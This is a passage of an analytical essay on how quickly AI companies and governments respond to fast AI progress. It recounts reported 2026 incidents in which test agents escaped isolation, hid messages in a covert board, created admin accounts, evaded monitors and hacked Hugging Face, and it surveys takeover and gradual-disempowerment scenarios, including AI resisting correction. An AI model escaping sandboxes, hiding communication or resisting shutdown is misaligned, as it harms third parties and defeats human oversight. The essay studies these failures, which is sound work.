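Speed makes some of these more likely, though it does not give an AI bad goals. Old safeguards are less likely to fit systems that have changed greatly, and defenders who need factories are less likely to contain a threat that spreads by itself.

The easiest premise for governments to make false is that nobody makes developers wait, because stopping research can be much quicker than regulating it well. If the law already allowed an official to halt AI research in a data centre, the regulator in the example could order a halt soon after month 4.5 and spend the rest of the year writing its rule. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing such options in advance, along with emergency plans and ways to verify that other countries are keeping to an agreement.

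But when progress is rapid, a country that pauses also falls behind faster. If one country halted its research at month 4.5 and a rival carried on, the rival's software would be 64 times better by month 16.5. At the old pace, the rival's software would be only about six times better after a year. The faster AI improves, the more each side stands to lose by stopping alone, so the more they need an agreement, which takes time to negotiate.

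Recovery also depends on when people act. Today a developer with a faulty model can retrain it, go back to an earlier one or pause. Lermen argues that developers could not count on any of these options with a misaligned system far beyond human ability, because it might resist correction and prevent its own replacement. People would therefore have to halt development before anyone built a system able to resist a halt.

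## How long do companies and governments take to respond?

Developers have already had to halt AI systems that were acting outside their control. The best-documented case is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The models' agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, because they inferred that the test answers might be there.

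Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to review only events between 7 and 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the earlier warning signs and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened. As a result, the evidence about OpenAI's response time comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

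### Ten weeks of warning signs

On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files it couldn't reach to fill in a spreadsheet. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking for a file, and such notes gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

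On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and staff discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline on 5 July and by the next day had blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

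AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

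OpenAI took nine days to notice the break-in. By then, 23 days had passed since the alert on 27 June, and about eight weeks since the sightings in late May. People saw what the agents were doing quite early, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't realise how much the message board mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also had an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do in its products, but had not been using it in these tests. When staff later ran the reviewer on records of the hack, it flagged many dangerous actions.

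Staff made repairs quickly in early July, but the agents got back onto the internet the day after testing resumed. The repairs had closed particular holes without changing the models' tendency to look for others. One of the models had also been in training while the first message board existed, and its agents built a new one out of folder names. A company that responds within days can therefore still need weeks to respond adequately.

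Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company, it acted much faster. On 20 July it stopped the test, disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. Even with full authority over its own computers, OpenAI needed nine days to find and stop every copy it was looking for.

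### Pauses that outsiders heard about late

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in response.

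OpenAI's later statements allow us to date this pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI announced the pause to the public on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It didn't announce the restart until 23 October. Anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause lasted four weeks, although training had been running again for most of that time.

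During the pause, OpenAI moved training into more isolated environments and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there were more difficult routes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported flaws from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these flaws to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards in its products, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

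In the same exercise, OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a program that compresses data for a great deal of web software. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so most users went months without the fix.

Companies have also been slow to discover older incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). In one case, California alleges, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites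 in June. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, starting in April. If other incidents remain undiscovered, the typical time to notice one is longer than the known cases suggest.

### What governments did

The table separates noticing, deciding and carrying out the decision. A law often has no single event behind it, so its noticing date is the date somebody formally proposed it.

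| Response | Event | Noticed | Decided | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 20 July | 20–29 July |
| OpenAI after the September escape | September 2026 | By 20 September | By 20 September | Paused from 20 September to 1 October |
| California's lawsuit over the hack | 11–13 July 2026 | 21 July, from OpenAI's disclosure | Subpoena in October | Sued on 16 November |
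| California's SB 53 | None | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Early 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: powers over general-purpose AI | None | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk uses | None | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | 10 March 2019 | Same day | 11–13 March | 11–13 March |

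California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI about four months after the hack. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and that the hack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has faced the same problem. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the incidents to the state and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. Bonta is seeking court orders as well as penalties. The lawsuit came too late to help stop the agents, which had been offline since July, but it could make companies more careful with later models.

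New laws take longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Commission gained its powers to enforce those rules in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply in the same month, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

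American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after it was signed. Both require the largest developers to report serious safety incidents. Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, counted from when they learn of the incident. Such a deadline would have saved almost no time in OpenAI's case, because the delay came while its staff failed to see what was happening. The company told the public one day after connecting its agents to the hack.

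Diplomacy falls somewhere in between. President Trump and President Xi of China agreed in late September to share information about the dangers of AI, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. That is quick for two rivals, but an agreement to share information doesn't commit either country to act on it. Shortly afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

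Aviation shows that officials can move much faster. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the EU's aviation regulator on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. Regulators already had the power to ground aircraft, so no legislature had to meet. They also knew where the aircraft were and didn't need to understand the fault before acting.

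However, another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The American regulator responded by telling pilots how to handle the fault, and the aircraft kept flying. The grounding came four and a half months after that first crash. As with OpenAI's alert on 27 June, people saw a warning sign and responded, but misjudged how serious it was.

The two cases differ most in who decided to end the halt. The American regulator kept the 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months, until it was satisfied with Boeing's changes. OpenAI decided after 11 days that it was ready to resume, and it didn't need any public authority to agree. OpenAI may have been right, and repairing a computer network is usually quicker than certifying an aircraft.

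### How much AI changes in the meantime

METR measures AI's progress by its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In several recent measurements, this doubles about every four months. Chan and colleagues make a rougher comparison for AI research, in which the best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. If that means going from 30 seconds to eight hours, it is nearly ten doublings in about three and a half years, or again about one every four months.

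At that rate, time horizons grow by about 5 percent in the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents to the hack. They almost double in the four months California took to sue, and grow eightfold in the year between the RAISE Act's signing and the date it takes effect. The EU's five years began when progress was slower. METR's earlier estimate was that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Even at that slower rate, they would have grown about 500-fold between the Commission's proposal and the start of its enforcement powers.

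The leading AI model also changes quickly. The top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has typically held first place for about seven weeks. At that rate, seven models would lose first place in the year before a law took effect, so a law that named particular models would be out of date almost at once.

None of this shows that governments are too slow. A doubling time says how fast an ability grows, while a response time is a length of time, and comparing them requires knowing how much growth separates the first sign from the danger. If a sign appears when AI can do tasks of length *S*, control becomes impossible to recover at length *C*, and the doubling time is *d*, then

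warning time = *d* × log₂(*C*/*S*).

Suppose a clear sign appears when AI can handle tasks of one working day, or eight hours. If the danger begins at tasks of one working month, about 167 hours, the length of tasks AI can handle must first double 4.4 times, which gives people about 17 months to respond. If it begins at tasks of one working week, they have about nine months. A regulator that needs a year would be in time only in the first case, although AI progresses at the same speed in both. Nobody knows the value of *C*, or whether the length of tasks is even the right thing to measure. The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, so people will have less time if AI speeds up its own development.

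Both measures of progress are also flawed as measures of danger. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable to take over anything. A tiny improvement can change who holds first place on Epoch's index. With ten companies releasing models at different times of year, first place could change often even if the whole field were progressing slowly.

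The response times are just as hard to interpret, because they don't show how fast institutions could act. New York's legislators chose to give companies time to prepare, and the EU postponed deadlines it could have kept. Both might act sooner in a recognised emergency. But the laws in the table mostly require companies to publish plans, assess risks and report incidents. Stopping research by law, and getting rival countries to do the same, would be more contentious and could take longer.

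The spread of models also limits the time to respond. Chan and colleagues cite Edwards and Emberson's finding that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. If this gap holds, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in one company's model has roughly four months before something similar is available to everyone. After that, it can still prepare defences, but it can't remove the ability by shutting down one company. California's laws and lawsuits would come too late to prevent this spread, since even SB 53 took about a year to go from proposal to taking effect.

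### What an exercise can measure

War games are a better way to find out how quickly people decide than waiting for real emergencies. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments run games in which players respond to an intelligence explosion. They point to the tabletop exercise behind *AI 2027* and to RAND's "Infinite Potential" series, which includes a scenario called "cyber surprise".

An exercise of this kind can show that two departments each think the other has the power to halt a data centre, or that nobody knows whom to call at an AI company. It shows much less about how many days a real response would take, because the organisers decide when players learn of the danger, and players get through weeks of events in an afternoon. Players also know that something is about to go wrong, whereas OpenAI's staff on 27 June did not know this and mistook an attack in progress for a test that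 could safely continue.

Technical drills test safeguards rather than people's decisions. When OpenAI had its agents try to break out of its own systems, it was checking whether its barriers held and its monitors raised an alarm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication between supposedly isolated tasks among the agents' findings, and the trouble in May had begun the same way. A drill that also tested people's decisions would send such an alarm to on-call staff without warning and measure how long they took to stop the agents.

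### Deciding before the alarm

OpenAI has since written a rule for such alarms. Its new monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause should therefore come about an hour after detection.

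More importantly, the new rule makes doubt a sufficient reason to stop a test. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The rule shortens the time people take to decide because they have already settled the hardest question, which is how much evidence justifies the disruption of stopping.

The rule works only if a monitor flags the activity as dangerous, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. If the system raised ten false top-priority alarms a week and staff cleared nine in time, OpenAI would still have to interrupt its research about once a week. Managers would soon want to raise the threshold, and OpenAI can change the rule because it wrote it.

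A government could agree on triggers in the same way. Legislators would debate in advance what evidence should lead to a halt, and an official would then only have to establish that the evidence existed. Aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX within days because legislators had given them that power long before. But a trigger is useful only if the government receives the evidence in time. In the earlier 17-month example, the first doubling of software quality ends at month 4.5. If companies reported every quarter, with a month to prepare each report, the government would learn of the doubling at month 7, when software would be more than three times as good as at the start. With annual reports, it would learn at month 13, when software would be about twenty times as good.

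Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. These figures would help a government tell whether an intelligence explosion was likely or had begun. Companies would also report incidents involving AI systems they use internally. These reports would address secrecy by giving governments information that companies already have. They would not have revealed the message board's importance in June, when OpenAI's own leaders hadn't understood it.

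Outside evaluators might have noticed something the staff missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. The agreements address secrecy by both companies and models, but they don't slow AI development. As announced, they cover access and publication, not the power to order a halt.

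Chan and colleagues compare stronger forms of outside supervision to the inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at power plants. The regulator can order a reactor to shut down, but an evaluator who can only publish a report has to persuade the company or a government, and the government may then need months to act.

Their proposals for pacing address speed directly by limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, which lengthens the warning time. If a regulator needs twelve months to respond and wants capabilities to double no more than twice in that time, the limit has to be one doubling every six months. Such a limit would work even if nobody was hiding anything. But a government would have to measure capabilities to enforce it, so it would also need the reporting that addresses secrecy. Chan and colleagues warn that officials could abuse this power, for example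 by slowing every company except one they favoured.

Other preparations shorten the last stage, in which people carry out a decision. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators work out beforehand how to pause particular research without switching everything off. This needs preparation because an order to stop a model does little unless somebody knows where all the copies are, as shown by the version that OpenAI found still running on 29 July. Emergency plans would settle who is in charge if AI progress becomes extreme, and what they may do.

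In its August account of the hack, OpenAI also called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves." An automatic system can cut an agent's network connection within seconds, but like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, it works best against dangers that people already know about. People still have to decide whether to train the next model, and they can spend as long on that decision as they are willing to make developers wait.

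## Could catastrophe come without fast progress?

The slower AI improves, the longer people can safely deliberate. If AI's abilities took twenty years to double, even the EU's five years from proposal to enforcement would seem quick. But extra time helps only if people can still change course once they decide to. Several writers describe futures in which AI takes over more and more of the world's work in plain view, and people gradually lose the ability to change course.

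### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that aren't. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to serve easily measured goals much better than goals that are hard to measure.

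People would therefore give AI systems measurable goals that approximate what they want. A police force, for example, might have a system reduce reported crime. At first the system would do this by preventing crime, but if it searched hard enough it would find other methods, such as suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. Companies would make more of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors trying to do good with their money would end up with advisers who only convince them that they are succeeding.

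For a while, people notice these problems, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. This works until the system becomes too complex for them to work out the fixes themselves. They then give that job to AI, which also optimizes for something measurable. Christiano doubts that there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people will be getting richer and AI's growing influence will look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Voters may demand reform without knowing what to ask for, and any country that sharply slows AI down will fall behind economically and militarily.

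He also describes a more violent ending. Training may produce systems that seek influence and at first gain it by being useful. Once society depends on enough of them, a war or a serious cyberattack could set off a chain of failures that people can't recover from. Smaller failures would come first, but if people fix those promptly, they may never see one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

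This account needs no sudden jump, but Christiano wrote that fast progress makes these problems worse. He was scared "even if we have several years", but he didn't claim that the danger would be as great over half a century. His slow version also requires AI to corrupt nearly every independent check. For example, if a police force suppressed complaints, burglary victims would still know they had been robbed, and a survey of them would expose the false crime figures unless the survey was corrupted too.

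### Small harms and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, household devices have become a route for cyberattacks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

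By the time the attack triggers the catastrophe, society has already begun to lose its ability to correct problems, because disruptions that institutions would once have absorbed now reinforce each other. People can see all these harms, but none looks like a threat to humanity, and the experts who study each kind seldom work together.

Such harms can accumulate slowly, but only if they occur faster than society repairs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disruptions reduce a country's ability to cope with a crisis by 10 points a year, and that the country restores 8. Its ability would fall from 100 points to 40 in thirty years. If the country could restore 10 points a year, its ability would not decline. Kasirzadeh's own scenario relies on fairly rapid change, since companies adopt AI too quickly for workers to retrain.

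She is less convincing on why the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That helps explain how a collapse could become global, but the world recovered from most of that disruption. Long blackouts would also shut down much of the AI.

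### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a better reason to expect permanence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because these systems need people to function. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers.

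If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, but automated forces would remove that limit on their power. Culture also changes, because AI systems could keep spreading an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it. Until now, such ideologies tended to die with those communities. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum, singles out the argument about ideology as a great point.

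None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone. A manager who replaces a department with AI gets the service she paid for. If she refuses to replace it, a competitor may take her customers, and a country that refuses may lose ground to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government supports unemployed citizens with money from AI companies, they can still buy food, but their income now comes from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

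The early signs could also be reassuring. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last. People can no longer correct the course once they have no labour, money or obedience left to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues don't say when that would happen, and many people could be living comfortably at the time.

A long warning might not help if the time needed to respond keeps growing. Suppose the last chance to restore human influence will pass in thirty years, and the job would take five years if people began today. If it always took five, they could wait until year 25. But suppose the time needed doubles every five years, as human skills disappear and the companies that profit gain political power. At year 10 the job would take twenty years, which is all the time left, so anyone who began later would fail.

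### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

A LessWrong post, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, considers a more favourable scenario in which the first superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, experiments on weaker AI teach people useful lessons about stronger AI, and automated defences stop any sudden takeover attempt. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority controls the solar system. The post still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, though it considers 80 very unrealistic.

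The argument relies on natural selection among digital minds, which can copy and modify themselves. Those that most want to expand will leave the most copies. If one mind in a thousand belongs to a group that grows by 20 percent a year, while the rest grow by 10 percent, that group makes up half the population after about 80 years. Once no unclaimed resources can be found nearby, the group's members have a reason to take what humans hold. Human empires, whose rulers had ordinary human morals, repeatedly took resources from weaker peoples.

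Kinder AI systems might see this coming and agree to prevent it, but they would have to do so while they were still strong enough to enforce the agreement. The author thinks even a year's delay could be too long, because digital minds might go through hundreds or thousands of years' worth of change in that time. So the takeoff is smooth but not slow, and much of the danger comes from how fast the minds think and reproduce.

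One commenter objected that if a region of space were easy to defend, the slower-growing groups would survive, though they would lose distant galaxies. Another thought powerful agents could look after everyone else with a trivial share of their resources, if they wanted to. A third distrusted the remedy, arguing that someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could not have planned a safe route to the present, and that anyone given enough power today to control the whole future might use it cruelly. The author accepts that people might reach good safeguards without a clear plan, but insists that they need to do so early.

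The selection argument is sound if some minds keep growing faster than others and nobody interferes. The forecast of 10 to 80 years is much weaker, because no one knows how large the differences in growth would be or how well defences would work.

### Would people let it happen?

Slow harms give people time for trial and error, as Barnett argued when he denied that everything would depend on a single critical system. If AI tutors made children worse at reading, schools could find out within a few years and change the tutors. Trial and error is harder when the harm takes away people's power to try something else.

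Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out the people who would fight back. He reads Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group as describing feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. He expects people who lose their jobs or their independence to organise, and he points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects countries to respond differently, so one country's mistakes needn't spread to the others. He suggests that even the expectation of a catastrophe could provoke enough opposition to prevent it.

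This is a fair criticism of any story in which the public just watches. But Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and he expects workers and investors who depend on AI to form a powerful group on the other side. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they think automated surveillance and policing could eventually make it ineffective, so it matters a great deal whether people resist before that happens. Timing matters for strikes too, since writers can put pressure on studios by striking only while studios need them.

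Societies have reversed slow harms before. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. In the United States, smoking fell from more than 40 percent of adults in the mid-1960s to under 12 percent in 2022, despite decades of lobbying and advertising by tobacco companies. Climate change is less encouraging, because economies already depended on fossil fuels by the time people understood the danger. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias, since only societies that avoided ruin are still here to study their own history. In the successful cases, the voters, courts and scientists who opposed an industry had power that did not depend on it. Gradual disempowerment would weaken this kind of independent opposition.

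### Would it be a catastrophe?

People often benefit from giving up control, as patients do when they trust a doctor. Hanson expected that even a small share of a machine economy would keep people comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues call comfort without influence *relative disempowerment* and distinguish it from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to get food or land. They regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards what it values.

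Whether they are right depends partly on values. Someone who cares mainly about welfare might accept the comfortable version, and someone who thinks digital minds could live worthwhile lives might even welcome it. But unlike a patient, who can change doctors, people who had permanently handed over control would have no remedy if the systems in charge later treated them badly. The comfortable version is therefore safe only if those systems keep treating people well indefinitely. A gradual transfer need not be a catastrophe, but an irreversible one would be very risky even if it began well.

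### How could people tell in time?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and whether elections still change what governments do. Most of these figures would measure how much influence people had given up, but not whether they could take it back. For example, a government that let AI draft 90 percent of its laws might still be able to stop using it after an election, while one that used AI for only 40 percent might have nobody left who could do the work.

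Evidence about reversal would be more useful.

| Test | The slide looks correctable if | It looks irreversible if |
|---|---|---|
| A government restricts a profitable use of AI | Companies comply and the rule lasts | Companies evade the rule or get it repealed |
| An organisation switches off its AI for a week | Staff keep essential services running | Nobody remembers how to do the work |
| Workers strike or voters change the government | Policy changes | Policy continues as before |
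| A cyberattack or market crash occurs | Recovery is as quick as last time | Each recovery takes longer |
| One country holds back | Others join it, or it can bear the cost | It falls behind and gives up |

A single failed test would be weak evidence, since governments repeal many rules for good reasons. Several years of worsening results across the tests in the table would be much stronger evidence. Kasirzadeh describes finding signs that a society is nearing such a threshold as an open problem, so people may have to act before the evidence is clear. Organisations could begin the second test now, much as hospitals practise for power cuts.

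Catastrophe therefore does not require fast progress. Fast progress is one of several things that can prevent people from correcting a problem. They can also lose the means to correct it, however long they have known about it. AI would still have to become good enough to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, but that could take five years or fifty.

The case for catastrophe at the slower pace is weaker, however, because people would have to miss many more chances to act, including early ones when they still held nearly all the power. Even writers who call the process gradual often expect it to be quite quick. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. In most of those futures, the last people die between 2040 and 2050.
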